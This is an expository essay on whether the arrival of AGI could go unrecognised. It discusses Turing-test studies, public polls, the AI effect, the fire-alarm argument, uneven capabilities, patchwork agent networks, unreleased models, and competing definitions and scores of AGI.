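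The interrogators mostly weren't looking for intelligence, either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In some of their most accurate verdicts, they judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something they thought any AI would know. These interrogators already expected an AI to know more than a person. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Some of ELIZA's wins support this, since a few interrogators took it for human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

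*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) later tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs, and in only 40% when the AI had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89%, so the conversations differed in ways that a statistical tool could detect but people missed. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time on ELIZA, however, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

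People have also had trouble recognizing human group conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants asked to identify the human discussion were right 61% of the time.

These experiments show that text alone is enough for people to mistake a machine for a human, but not that people would call a machine intelligent once they knew what it was. Fluent text is no longer the sign of a thinking author that it once was. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models now routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

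### What the public tells pollsters

Few American adults now think first of robots when they think of AI, although the popular argument assumes that they do. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. The question did not mention "AGI", and people might picture something different when they hear that term.

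Most polls on whether a machine mind already exists are about sentience, which is a matter of experience rather than competence. The longest series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research group. The survey defined sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". The Sentience Institute reports that 18% of respondents in 2021, before ChatGPT, thought sentient AI already existed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of one in five for 2023. One in ten thought ChatGPT was sentient, so about half of those who believed sentient AI existed must have had another system in mind.

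In the same survey, 30% of respondents believed that AGI, in the sense of an AI able to perform any task a human can, already existed, according to a *New Scientist* report relayed by BroBible, an American news and entertainment site. No system of 2023 came close to that standard, so these respondents were mistaken, but they believed AGI had arrived without seeing it in human form.

These answers are three years old, and much more capable models have come out since. They also depend heavily on how the question is asked. One in five Americans said yes to a yes-or-no question about sentience, but when Ladak and colleagues asked how much pain and pleasure ChatGPT could feel, its average score was no different from a rock's. A minority who are sure that a machine can feel will hardly change the average if most other people answer zero.

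### The AI effect

Some people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, regardless of the machine's form. This habit is called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not really thinking. Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

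Tesler's own wording is a stronger claim than Hofstadter's version, which could be about a label, since engineers often rename a technique once it works. In Tesler's wording, intelligence itself is whatever machines cannot do, so no machine could ever have it and AGI could never be recognised.

The AI effect is sometimes justified. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of positions, yet it could do nothing but play chess. It was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. But it would be a mistake to reject every test in this way, even when one system passes them all.

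Jones and Bergen's interrogators may have been showing a form of the effect. They preferred to ask about feelings and daily life rather than the arithmetic, chess and poetry Turing had imagined, perhaps because computers had become so good at those subjects.

A human body would not protect a machine from the AI effect. If a humanoid learned to fold towels in any house, people could say that folding towels is only motor control, just as they said that chess is only search. Putting a capable system into a humanoid could therefore help tell the two causes apart. If people fail to recognise the system because it has no human body, giving it one should change their minds. If the AI effect is responsible, the new body would make little difference, but people's opinion of the system should fall once they learn how it works or get used to what it can do.

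### Too little credit or too much

The lack of a human form seems to make people less willing to believe that a machine can feel, although conversation can partly make up for it, as ELIZA's users showed. It seems to have a smaller and less certain effect on how competent people think the machine is. People gave bodiless game-playing programs more credit for planning than they gave a robot puppy, and customers could find a machine competent without finding it humanlike.

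Step 2 is therefore probably false as stated, at least for competence. It remains plausible that people judge a system somewhat more generously when it has a human appearance or manner. But this weaker claim does not support step 3, because people who judge software only slightly less generously could still recognise a general system from its work. The polls even suggest that the more common mistake in 2023 was to think AGI had already arrived.

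These findings apply to machines that people can watch, talk to or read about. Participants rated Cicero above the other AIs on agency after reading two sentences about what it could do. The public has no such description of a system that a company keeps secret.

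## Other reasons an arrival could be missed

According to step 3 of the argument, people would miss a general system because it lacked human form. An arrival could also escape notice for four other reasons. A company might keep its system secret, AGI might come so gradually that no day stands out, its abilities might be so uneven that observers disagree about whether it has arrived, or its generality might belong to a network rather than to any single program. Researchers discuss these causes much more than the lack of a human body, and all four would apply to a humanoid too.

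### Gradual arrival

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the approach of AGI to driving towards a region with no sharp border. Suppose the region is the Scottish Highlands. The hills get steeper and the villages further apart, and passengers looking at the same landscape could argue about whether they have arrived. A hundred miles later, they would agree that they were in the Highlands but still disagree about when they had entered.

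On this view, AGI has no exact date of arrival, so the delay in recognizing it has no exact length. A definition with a numerical threshold would give a date, but the system that passed might be barely better than the one that had failed a month earlier. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, beginning with "the continuum of general intelligence".

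People often decide afterwards when a technology arrived. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds, and then a gust of wind wrecked it. It was useless as a vehicle, and we remember it as the first aeroplane largely because the brothers' later machines worked. They told the press about the flights in January 1904, but many people in Europe doubted them until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908. Many Brazilians still credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, whose aeroplane took off on wheels in Paris in 1906, whereas the Flyer had started from a rail.

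According to AGI Society, OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a similar suggestion about AGI in September 2026, saying that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can check that yet, and historians may choose a different date if the systems that eventually convince everyone come from a different line of research. The comparison with flight also understates the difficulty, because a language model does nothing as visible as an aeroplane leaving the ground.

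A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI would have set a formal date for recognising AGI, at least for those two companies. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine") recounts how they revised it. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it, and OpenAI would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced that trigger with calendar dates. The revenue sharing now ends in 2030 and Microsoft's licence in 2032, whatever the technology can do by then.

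If AGI arrived gradually, a humanoid body would not make its arrival any easier to date. A company could put a slowly improving model into a robot and launch the robot on a memorable day, but that day would only mark the product's launch.

### The missing fire alarm

A related argument holds that people will get no agreed warning before AGI arrives. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of the eight groups.

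Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish, so they try to appear calm and then take one another's calm as reassurance. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects many warning signs from AI, but none that will create this common knowledge.

One reason is that when a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers learn both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than they had thought. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Sceptics therefore have a good reason to discount each success, which the AI effect alone would not give them.

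The other reason is that the signs researchers say they are waiting for would come too late. In Yudkowsky's summary, they will believe AGI is close when they can see how to build it with their present tools, when their own work stops feeling hard, or when an AI's cleverness impresses them. Even people who went on to make a breakthrough have misjudged how close it was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

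The record since 2017 mostly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that machines have managed them all without convincing most people that it was near. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was near. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether ChatGPT was already an AGI, since it seemed smart in conversation, or whether that impression was wrong.

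In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies how AI may develop, argues that this picture puts too much weight on one decisive signal. She notes that even real fire alarms often fail to get groups moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with unresponsive actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. There was also no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. Evidence built up, discussion grew, and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early. Grace expects concern about AI to spread in the same way, though perhaps too slowly.

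One reader objected that this process had worked badly for Covid-19, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl. These are fair examples of people failing to act in time, which is different from failing to recognise a problem. Governments knew there was a pandemic well before they agreed on how to respond. So Grace's account could be right about how people come to recognise AGI even if it is too hopeful about what they do next.

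Yudkowsky's argument also supports the popular claim less than it first seems to. He says that no sign "short of actual AGI" will settle the matter, but this is a claim about warning beforehand, and everyone could still recognise AGI the day after it arrives. His argument doesn't show that AGI is near either, since he thinks the experts would feel much the same whether it was two years away or fifty.

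### Uneven ability

Another commenter on the essay argued that there may never be a day when a machine is about as capable as a person. Suppose being fully human-level takes three traits, A, B and C, and a machine acquires them one at a time. Researchers keep improving A while they work on B, and both while they work on C. By the time the machine is as good as a person at C, it is far better than any person at A.

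For example, a hypothetical system might reach human level at mathematics in 2025, at managing software projects in 2028 and at learning an unfamiliar job in 2034. An observer who averages the three abilities might announce AGI in 2027, because very high marks in mathematics pull up the average. One who requires most of the abilities would date it to 2028, and one who requires all of them would date it to 2034. These observers could agree about every test result and still date AGI's arrival up to seven years apart. "Human-level" would also be an odd description of the 2034 system, because its mathematics would have passed that level nine years earlier.

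Real systems have been uneven in this way for some time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call the range of AI skills "patchy", because a model may reason like a PhD student on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Experts have trouble predicting where the weak patches will be. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" is a typical one, and the question is what "it" means.)

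Language models reached about 90% on those puzzles in 2019. About seven years later, in November 2026, nearly all the models that Artificial Analysis tested in simulation still failed to load a dishwasher, although the panel had named the two tasks together.

Ordinary users can't easily see where a model is weak either. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers also set a task they had chosen because the model handled it badly, and there consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the experiment shows how two intelligent people could use the same system for a week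 and form opposite opinions of it.

These people would have noticed the system, however. They would have used it, seen what it could do and disagreed about what to call it. Putting it in a humanoid body might even lower their opinion of it, because movement is one of the things AI is worst at, and a clumsy robot looks less clever than a chatbot that can solve the same problems.

### Generality spread across a network

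Definitions of AGI usually assume that there is one system to judge, but the engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that there may not be. His model, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of programs that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The collection includes developers' tools that produce a new program when none exists for a task, so the whole can come to do almost anything, although no single part is general or pursues long-term goals of its own.

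Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that AGI may first appear in a similar form, which they call patchwork AGI. It would consist of many agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with tools), none of them general, that pass work to whichever agent is best at it. In their example, one agent coordinates the work on a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

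They expect AI to develop this way for financial reasons. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models that are good enough and then have to connect them. Shared protocols make this easier by letting agents find one another and exchange work. The network might become general slowly as it gained skills, or suddenly if someone installed a better program for assigning tasks. Such an upgrade probably wouldn't be announced as the arrival of AGI.

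Tomašev and colleagues say that such a system might have no clear moment of arrival and that people might not recognise it immediately. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also monitor how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Such monitoring would require records of how agents from many companies interact, which no outside evaluator could obtain by testing one model.

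The financial report is a weak example, though. By late 2026 a single agent with a web browser and the ability to run code could do all four jobs. The four agents could also be copies of one model, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the generality would then be in the model, and an ordinary test would find it. The hypothesis is more interesting when the parts differ and removing any one of them leaves a large gap in what the group can do.

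*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute by three writers connected with Google, makes a broader version of the claim. It suggests that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. The essay describes even a single agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, which "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in *Agent networks*, Neely, 2026). Neely, who advises companies on AI, also quotes the essay as placing the intelligence of these networks in their rules, procedures and feedback more than in any particular agent. This is a change for Agüera y Arcas, who had earlier looked for AGI in individual language models.

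*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the three, explains why they think of intelligence as social. It gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. In their view, the accounting system was more intelligent in its function than he was. They add that reasoning models produce something like a debate among several voices while working on a problem, and that prompting for more of this debate made the models more accurate on hard tasks. If a society of this kind exists inside one model, a tester can find it by testing that model, without searching the internet.

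Including people in the network creates a more serious difficulty. Even before computers existed, large companies could do things that no individual could. If any group of people and machines counts as AGI once it outperforms a person, AGI arrived centuries ago and the term is useless. Tomašev and colleagues answer that it matters who is in charge. A network that sets its own goals and hires people only for narrow or physical jobs would be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, whereas one that people direct would not. That distinction seems reasonable, but it will be hard to apply to a firm whose managers approve plans they no longer write.

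There is more evidence that agent networks exist than that any of them is general. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that such societies "have begun to emerge", with weaker forms already used in industry. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that their proposal concerned large future networks, not existing ones. Genewein also discusses a later stage, listing better coordination between agents as a route from AGI to superintelligence.

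Still, a system can change without anyone releasing a new model. The Huxiu article notes that a company may connect a model to its email one day, to its code the next and to its customer records a month later, without announcing each connection. It also reports a small documented case from August 2026, in which OpenAI found that it had run a safety evaluation of GPT-Live with supporting software that differed from the released version's. When the company repeated the evaluation, some results changed significantly, although the model had the same name.

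A network has no single body. Its owner could use a robot as the front end, and people who talked to the robot might well notice its general intelligence. They would then attribute that intelligence to the robot, although the work was done in a dozen data centres.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies usually have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after seven months of testing and adjustment. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which Reuters later linked to the company's work on reasoning models. The first of those models, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, ten months after the report. These are only two cases, and companies do not publish an average delay. The delay matters more when progress is fast, because models improve more in the same seven months.

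Several results of 2026 came from models that the public could not use. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a proof that an internal Anthropic model found and the company posted on December 2. It settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on a broad class of problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day.

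Anyone who judged AI in November only by the products on sale would therefore have underestimated it. But the makers advertised what their unreleased models could do, both results became public quickly, and in the second case a separate company had access to the model. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody outside a company can count the results it never publishes. A proof also shows great ability in only one field, so it is little evidence of how general the model is.

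Some outsiders now have more access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations the following month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators would almost certainly notice a model far more capable than anything on the market. But the arrangements are voluntary and cover only two companies, and the evaluators' job is to examine risks, not to announce AGI.

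Disclosure laws cover more companies but make less information public. Neither California's law nor the European Union's requires developers to report whether a system is an AGI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

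Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. California counts a model as "frontier" only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art, so a law based on computing power may not cover the next model that advances it.

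### How long a secret could last

The usual objection to a hidden AGI is that too many people would have to keep the secret. Employees talk, as the Q* story shows, and California's law now protects those who report a catastrophic danger. Building and running a large model takes chips, electricity and staff that competitors can see. A company with an AGI could also make a lot of money by selling it or telling investors about it.

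A system that could do most of a research laboratory's work might be worth more to the company that built it than it would be on sale to competitors, at least for a while. The company would then have a reason to sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own use. This makes a delay of months before the public found out quite plausible, but a longer delay would depend on no other developer catching up.

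Cryptography offers an example of outsiders catching up with secret research. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American researchers published the same method in 1977 without knowing of his work, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997. The capability therefore stayed out of public view for only about four years.

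Wartime secrecy was stricter still, and the atomic bomb is the most commonly cited example of a hidden technology. As Yudkowsky says, most of the world learned about it from the headlines about Hiroshima. The Soviet government had known for years because it had spies inside the project. If an AGI project leaked in the same way, a rival might know about it long before the public.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter who expected AGI later than he did accepted that a secret laboratory might already have a strong AI, but called this reasoning insufficiently probabilistic, because an absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. That evidence gets stronger the longer the secret would have had to last. In the formula from the first section, m is the probability that people would miss an AGI if it existed. For a model that finished training last week, m is close to 1, so we learn almost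 nothing from the lack of evidence. For a model supposedly running since 2020, m is small, because by now rivals should have built something similar and some of the staff should have talked. The same reasoning applies whether the hidden system is a chatbot or a humanoid robot.

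## How AGI is defined and what each definition demands

Whether an unreleased model is an AGI that the public has missed depends on what the model can do and which definition is used. Definitions differ on whether physical work counts, which people the system must match, how many tasks it must manage and whether it must be able to learn new ones.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work almost anywhere a human mind would otherwise be needed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term for Ben Goertzel's book in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book, published in 2007, made the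 term familiar. Most later definitions concern only what a system can do, whereas Gubrud's also concerned how it works.

### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work." In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) like that this definition does not depend on a system's inner workings and provides a possible measure in money. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. Economic value also seems to require that somebody use the system, which a law could prevent even if the system were able to do the work.

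The charter leaves open whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. iFeng's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns that AI capability must not outrun safety") gives a version of OpenAI's definition that mentions only cognitive work.

Including physical jobs might make less difference than it seems. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each. Software that outperformed all the office workers would cover only 40% of the workforce but 57% of the pay. If pay measures value, the software would meet the charter's definition without doing any physical work.

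*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would apply it once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

A profit target is easier to check but is a weaker measure of intelligence. Fletcher and Khan also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Under such a rule, a price war or a good year for advertising could change when AGI is declared. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection, noting that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

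### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with two scales, one for generality and one for performance compared with people. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging.

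Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what most people have meant by the term. They equate the labour-replacement threshold in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher, so on their reading the charter's definition is much stricter than most.

The restriction to *skilled* adults makes a large difference. Hardly anyone can translate Finnish into Japanese, so a system that did it badly would still beat the median adult. The Levels would compare that system only with people who know both languages. Burnell and colleagues, a later DeepMind group that includes both Morris and Legg, propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That would be a very low bar for translating Finnish, but their tests cover basic faculties such as attention, memory and social cognition, which everyone in the sample has.

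One proposed framework lists ten faculties and scores a system on each by the percentage of sampled people it outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably fail at some things most people can do. Nobody can yet produce a full profile, because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking).

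The Levels require a system to reach its standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and below 100, because people's abilities are uneven too and we still call people generally intelligent. They also allow only two values for generality, narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as depending on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. They describe systems with uneven abilities better, but they would not produce an arrival date until somebody decided which level was general enough.

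### The AGI score

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

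| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage means learning something today and still knowing it next week. Retrieval means recalling what one already knows. It includes 4 points for not making facts up, and both models scored zero on that part.

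Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Drawing a straight line through the two totals is a poor way to forecast AGI, because the storage score did not rise in the 29 months between the releases. Such a line would reach 100 in early 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

The total can hide a serious weakness. A system that got zero for memory storage and full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Such a system might write an excellent legal brief, but it could not learn a job because it would forget each day's training by the next morning.

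Other ways of combining the scores penalise the gap more. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. If the amnesiac system improved to 1 out of 10 on storage, its ordinary total would be 91% and its geometric mean 79%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for a similar index. A system must reach a minimum score in every family of abilities, and its score for each family is its worst result in that family, so a high score in mathematics cannot make up for a low one in memory.

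The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%.

None of this affects the definition itself, since a score of 100% requires full marks for everything. But the total can mislead anyone who uses it to judge how close a system is to AGI, because a system could reach 90% quickly and then stay there for ten years.

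Graders also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Developers compensate for the missing storage by letting a model read very long documents at once, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit the odd consequence that a model would become more intelligent whenever someone improved the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A model that relies on tools to make up for poor memory might therefore pass Burnell and colleagues' test but fail the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

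### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. As Fletcher and Khan summarize his objection, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough data or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar board game and become equally good at it, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, unless its designers had already built in most of what it needed to know.

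This measure doesn't set a threshold for AGI. The obvious one is learning unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do. By that standard, a model could know more than any human and still not be an AGI, because it learns new tasks much less efficiently.

### Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts

Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

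In September 2026 he still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, iFeng reported. On November 25 he gave a provisional estimate of 65% that it would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The change may be larger than 15 percentage points, because "by 2028" can include 2028 itself, which "before 2028" excludes.

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including original thought. In October 2026, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expected it in two to three years. According to iFeng, he had long said five to ten years, then shortened this to three to five at the start of 2026. Part of the latest change is due to the passing of time. Three to five years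 from early 2026 is 2029 to 2031, while two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029. The near end of his range is only a few months earlier, and the far end is more than a year earlier.

Hassabis and Legg give similar dates for AGI, but Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval between the two would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something similar at least a year earlier.

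Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". In the version Kanchwala reports, the system would know only what people knew in 1911 and would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. iFeng describes a version with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Almost every physicist who ever lived would fail, so the test compares the machine with the best human thinking. No one person has the full range of abilities that this test and the symphonies would require.

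### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Physical work? | Which people? | Share of tasks | Cost limit? | Must learn new skills? | Abilities or economic effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Unspecified | Most, by economic value | No | Not stated | Ability to do paid work; effects on some readings |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No | Median skilled adult | Most; percentage left open | No | Yes | Abilities |
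| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Well-educated adult | All those listed | No, but speed counts | Yes | Abilities |
| Chollet's efficiency | No | People learning the same task | None; tasks must be new | Limits experience, not money | Yes, by definition | Abilities |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | No | Implied | Abilities |
| Hassabis's AGI | No | The full human range | All cognitive abilities | No | Yes | Abilities |

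None of the six definitions sets a limit on cost. A system that did a clerk's work as well as the clerk, but for $1,000 an hour, could be an AGI even though no employer would want it. Some definitions written for forecasting surveys do require machines to be cheaper than workers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. Their distinction allows for AGI to exist for years before it is cheap enough to change many jobs.

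### Which definitions GPT-6 Astra meets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Astra meets some of the easier definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the far weaker models of 2023 were general enough to qualify, and Morris and colleagues put those models at the Emerging level.

Astra fails Legg's and Hassabis's definitions, if we accept their judgement. Legg said in September that it was too early to announce AGI, and Hassabis forecast the month after Astra came out that AGI was two to three years away. Both work for a competitor, but each is the best authority on what he meant by AGI.

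The charter's definition is harder to apply. Legg said that Astra did not meet OpenAI's standard either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would call a worker with those success rates "highly autonomous". Still, nobody has compared Astra with people across most paid work, so we don't know whether it meets the charter's definition for desk jobs. If the definition includes manual jobs in proportion to the number of people who do them, Astra does not meet it.

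Astra probably also fails the AGI score, which requires full marks for storage. Huxiu notes that the model invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments but discarded it after each task, so nothing accumulated between tasks. On Chollet's measure, the same behaviour counts partly in Astra's favour, because it was more efficient in these environments than the median person. But its score on one set of problems varied by 37 percentage points depending on the interface. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 100% on an adapted test setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

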